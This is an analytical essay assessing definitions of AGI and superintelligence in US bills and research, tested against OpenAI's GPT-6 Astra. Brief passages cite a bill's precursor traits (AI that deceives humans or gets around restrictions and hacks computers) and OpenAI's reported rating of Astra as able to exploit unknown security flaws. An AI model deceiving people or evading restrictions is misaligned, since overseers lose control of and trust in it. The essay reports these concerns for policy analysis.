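The legal scholar Jonas Schuett has proposed six criteria for a legal definition. It should not cover cases that the law's purpose doesn't require (over-inclusiveness) or miss cases that it does (under-inclusiveness). It should be precise, so that it is clear whether each case falls under it, and understandable, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle. It should also be practicable, meaning that it takes little effort to apply, and flexible enough to cope with technical progress.

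| Criterion | Section 1535: AGI | S. 2938: superintelligence | Sanders-Casar: superintelligence and precursors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No limit, but little harm | Doubtful | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Passes | Partly | Mostly passes |
| Precise | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Understandable | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Practicable | Hardly matters | Fails | Fails |
| Flexible | Passes | Passes | Passes |

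Section 1535 has no definition to assess, so its results are unusual. It leaves out no important systems, because the committee can consider any system more advanced than today's.

S. 2938's definition of superintelligence may be too broad because "human" might mean an average adult, and an AI that matches average adults at most things may not be what worries Hawley and Blumenthal. The definition's three conditions reduce that problem but make it more likely to be too narrow. A system could design weapons better than any human and still not count as superintelligent under the bill because it can't modify itself.

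Sanders and Casar's bill avoids most gaps by giving several grounds for prohibiting a system, but each extra ground makes the bill more likely to cover systems that pose no great danger. Schuett argues that laws should name the specific techniques, uses and capabilities that create risk instead of relying on the term "artificial intelligence". The bill's list of precursors partly does this. "Help design a biological weapon" is far easier to test than "exceed human cognition", but "deceive humans" and "greatly accelerate" would need much more detail to meet the criterion of precision.

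All three texts are flexible because they refer to human ability or to AGI, not to a particular technique or number. The compute threshold in S. 2938 is precise but will go out of date. The Secretary of Energy may propose a replacement, which takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution approving it.

The ban would be more precise if it specified which humans to compare the AI with, which tasks to test and what the pass mark is, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its definition of AGI. It would also be much harder to apply, because somebody would have to test the AI and a large number of professionals in every desk job. As a compromise, the new department could publish a shorter set of tests and update it each year. Developers would then know whether the ban covered their systems, but they could also keep their systems' scores just below the pass mark.

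### Why a plan can be vaguer than a ban

A vague definition causes mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on what the definition triggers. If the Pentagon's committee spends a meeting on a system that turns out not to be AGI, it loses little time and may still learn something useful. If a prosecutor mistakes an ordinary model for superintelligence, an engineer could go to prison. The opposite mistake could be far worse, if a court allowed a system that really could overpower people.

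The Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid, and courts can strike down one that is too vague. A law that only instructs officials to write a report doesn't have this problem, because nobody risks prison by misreading it.

A vague ban on superintelligence can also deter developers from building systems well below the line that legislators had in mind. A developer who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a court would call its next model superintelligent might well decide not to build it. The ban's sponsors may see this as an advantage, since a wide safety margin makes sense if crossing the line could be irreversible. But legislators could get the same margin more fairly by setting a lower, clear threshold, such as a fixed amount of compute.

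A definition can be too vague even for planning, as RAND's policy exercises suggested. One member of the Pentagon's committee might be planning for software that drafts orders faster than a staff officer, and another for a system that could run a whole campaign. They could sign the same report while disagreeing about what it recommends. The committee can write its own working definition and revise it at the next meeting if it works badly, but a company facing a criminal ban can't change the definition in the law.

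Cappelletti reported that the ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both it and S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass them. In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That is narrower than a ban on superintelligence, but the bill would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that the current bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason. The definition would have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from one that fixes a bug in its developer's training code, which companies already use AI to do every day.

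## The definitions applied to one system: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had apparently ended in April, so no licence or revenue share depended on either claim. The claims are still a useful test of the definitions because they concern a single system with many published results.

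### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI president Greg Brockman hedged on whether Astra is AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether it qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

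The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang's post credited Astra and added that OpenAI would soon have another 400,000 of Nvidia's chips. He made the claim about AGI without qualification. He had already said in March that AGI existed, but Fortune (2026) explains that his interviewer had proposed an unusual test, which was whether an AI could build a technology business worth $1 billion. TechSpot reports that on a later earnings call Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, though almost no definition would count an AI that qualifies only for certain tasks as general.

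Neither man gave a definition or a test in September. The Next Web reports that Brockman was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase doesn't appear in his quoted remarks, and it doesn't specify which humans. Both men also had a financial interest in the claim. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia, which sold chips to OpenAI, had invested $30 billion in it in February. As The Next Web points out, that doesn't make the claim false.

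### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the release, the AGI Society compared Astra's public results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) opens with the caveat that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

Astra's results varied widely. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (extremely hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI reports that the OSWorld tasks took Astra about 40 minutes each. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, so some of these figures may have changed.

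Astra had no results for several of the older tests. One is the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it creates something its designers can't explain. For this test and the Turing Test, the AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also distinguished Astra's results from those of a stronger model. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra translated it into a form a computer can check. The proposed proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have produced it.

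The comparison includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose for a bet in December 2024. Marcus, a scientist, is a well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, expects rapid progress. They agreed that an AI doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

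| Human level required | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write newspaper-quality obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

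The pass mark is high, since a system that did everything in the first two rows would still need to do two tasks from the last row. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI.

Astra has come close to at least two of the tasks. It learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also converted the Navier–Stokes proof, though a later clarification of the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. On the day of the release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be partly because nobody had run the tests. The bet is about whether each task is feasible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks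 of one person's work, so its judges could decide that AI can do a task nobody has yet tried.

### Two scores on the same games

Brockman announced on X that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", but ARC Prize had published two sets of scores from different test setups. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them.

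| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned. With the adapter, it scored above 96% at every setting. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games but had trouble retaining what it had worked out. Its best score with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

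The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. With it, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness too, and using that harness for every model lets ARC Prize compare different companies' models on equal terms. If a definition set the pass mark at 90%, Astra would pass with one harness and fail with the other, even though the games and the model's weights would be the same. A claim that Astra is AGI is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software around the model.

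### Evidence on practical work

Astra scores lower on more practical tests than it does on puzzle games. The AGI Society lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents. Without a human score for comparison, these figures don't show whether Astra works as well as a professional.

Axios wrote on the day of the release that it was not yet clear how well Astra could do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

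### Which definitions Astra meets

Astra is a highly capable foundation model, because that definition only requires a model to match or beat humans "often".

Astra is almost certainly a frontier model too. California's definition sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, which would pass that threshold within twelve days at 10^15 operations a second each. Anderljung and colleagues count a model as frontier if it could have dangerous capabilities. According to Axios, OpenAI rates Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

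Astra is at least Emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's grid. Nobody can say whether it is Competent AGI, because that level requires matching the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, and nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on a wide enough range of tasks.

Whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter also cannot be judged, because of the word "most" in "most economically valuable work". OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, and the latest Remote Labor Index results predate the model. Even good scores on both would not cover physical work or settle what to count when measuring "most".

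Burnell and colleagues would want a profile of ten scores, one for each faculty, each compared with a sample of adults. No such profile exists for Astra. Even a system above the adult median on nine faculties would not meet the definition if it were below the median on the tenth.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives no verdict either, since nobody can calculate it and it has no pass mark.

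ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to be able to acquire any human skill. Astra met the standard for efficiency on one set of games, but no number of further successes could prove that it can acquire every other skill, and one failure could disprove it. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Superhuman adaptable intelligence is equally hard to confirm, because its definition also refers to "any" task humans can do.

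Astra doesn't meet the definition of high-level machine intelligence used in the Grace surveys, because that definition covers "every" task. Astra can't repair a roof, for example, and no other machine available today could do everything Astra can't.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work but requires AI to outperform strong professionals in "every" desk job, so falling short in one would be enough to fail. None of the results above compares Astra with such professionals, so they don't show whether it meets this definition either.

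Metaculus's harder question requires a system to assemble a model car. Nobody has shown Astra doing so, and its skill at mathematics can't compensate.

Whether Astra meets the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues probably depends on what counts as "storage". Astra has no official score. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, but it affects the score under this definition. AGI requires 100%, and Astra can't score more than 90% if it relies on a scratchpad.

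Aguirre's first definition of superhuman general-purpose AI doesn't specify a reference group, so it is unclear whether Astra meets it. His later wordings compare the system with top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and Astra very probably doesn't meet those. The word "simultaneously" also means that the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't count toward Astra, because another model produced it.

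These results don't show that Astra is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. "Practically every field" includes general wisdom and social skills, which the benchmarks above don't test, and "much smarter" also requires a wide margin.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act might outlaw Astra anyway. One of the bill's precursor characteristics is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and OpenAI's assessment of Astra describes something close to that ability.

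### Whether AGI has arrived

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before Brockman and Huang said it had. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes it arrived with language models. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He suggests that predicting text is special because doing it well requires knowledge of the world and lets people ask a model for almost anything.

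This position is consistent and fits the word "general" better than many definitions do. But a model that accepts any request may still fail to do most of what it is asked. On this view, Astra's release did not change whether AGI exists, so it gives Brockman and Huang little support for dating AGI's arrival to September 2026.

A 2026 essay in *Nature* went further and argued that AI already had human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Astra's results weaken this reply a little, because ARC-AGI-3's private games were unfamiliar to it and it invented its own notation to keep track of their rules. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them is only limited evidence of real-world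 flexibility.

Marcus called Astra impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. But he doubted that the ability was robust and predicted many problems with open-ended tasks. These are claims about what Astra can do, so further testing could prove him wrong.

Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra helps him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd reason to deny that a system is human-level, because an AI that could do everything an experienced researcher does, only faster, would meet many of the definitions above. The lack of creativity is a more serious objection, though it is Goertzel's impression from using the model rather than a test result.

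Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how models learn. He argues that a truly intelligent system would reason better than people despite being more compact and having read far less. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn a game, but only after training on vastly more text than anyone could read. Bach's standard would exclude Astra even if it could do every job. His standard is close to Chollet's, which counts a system's prior knowledge against it.

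### Whether AGI can be defined without choosing the tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove that disputes like this one have no answer until someone chooses a set of tasks. The paper replaces "A is AGI" with a longer statement:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

- A is the AI system.
- T is the set of tasks that count.
- μ (mu) is how often each task comes up, in other words its weight.
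- Π (pi) is the way of scoring performance.
- B is the budget of computing, memory, time, practice and tools.

A system must meet nine requirements, including breadth, learning within a task, tool use and accurately estimating its chance of success. Breadth means reaching a pass mark on a randomly drawn task with at least a given probability, such as 90%.

Astra's average score depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. It is 92% if FrontierMath counts for nine tenths of the total and AutomationBench for one tenth, but 47% if those weights are reversed. Anyone who says that Astra is "generally" good therefore has to choose a weighting.

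Majumdar's stronger conclusions are less well supported. The proof that AGI is relative compares a test consisting only of a task the system does well with one consisting only of a task it does badly. This shows that the verdict can depend on the test, but a single task is not a credible test of generality. The proof doesn't establish whether sensible mixtures of tasks would also produce different verdicts.

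Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes to the mixture can make a system stop being AGI, but the theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the evaluator tolerates. Suppose the evaluator tolerates failure on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 5%. If we replace 1% of the test with a task the system always fails, its failure rate rises to 5.95% and it still passes. We would have to replace more than 5% of the test to make it fail. A tiny change matters only to a system already close to the pass mark.

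Another of the paper's theorems shows that the lowest average a system can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task. A system that passes every task on the list therefore passes whatever the weights, so people would still have to agree on the list, but not on how much each item counts. This is an advantage of definitions that use "every" or "all" over those that use "most", although requiring every task makes them much harder to meet.

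The paper's last major result is that no computer program can examine the description of any AI and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding such questions about what programs do. The theorem may not apply here, because Majumdar gives every system a limited budget, and running a program for a fixed number of steps shows what it does in those steps. Even if the result holds, it rules out only a perfect method that works for all systems. An evaluator who draws 300 tasks at random from a mixture and sees no failures can still be about 95% confident that the failure rate on that mixture is below 1%.

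### Whether to fix the rule before the claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reaches a similar conclusion from a governance perspective. It argues that more evidence about AI can't settle whether AGI has arrived until people agree on the definition, the comparison group, the tasks and who certifies the result.

To help them choose, the paper rates types of definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether they can be tested, require breadth, specify the role of autonomy, specify the comparison, and stay stable over time. None rates high on all five. Definitions based on beating people at a flexible list of tasks do worst, with four lows. The cognitive tests of Hendrycks and colleagues and Chollet's approach each get three highs. The author did the scoring alone, and some of it looks generous. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues get a high for testability,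 although they accept that two graders may give the same system different totals.

The paper adds an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rule. Huang's claim does badly on this audit because it had no written definition or certifier and came from the head of a company with a large stake in OpenAI. The paper acknowledges that a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false, so the audit can't show that Huang was wrong, but it shows why his word shouldn't settle the matter.

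In one respect, evidence matters more than the argument implies. Better scores on the ARC tests have removed one of the paper's reasons for doubting an earlier claim that AGI had arrived, without any change of definition. If a system met every serious definition, people could agree that it was AGI without choosing among them. The choice matters for systems like Astra, which meet some definitions but not others.

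A definition of AGI can be set early and still be poor. An example is the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on long before anyone claimed to have met it.

Marcus and Brundage's bet is a better model because it set the tasks, pass mark and deadline almost two years before Astra, and left the verdict to judges acceptable to both sides. But it didn't prevent an argument about moving goalposts. Forrester complains that Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then shifted the debate to the bet's ten tasks. Both standards existed before September 2026, so Marcus didn't invent either to exclude Astra. However, someone with two fixed definitions can still choose which one to use after seeing the results.
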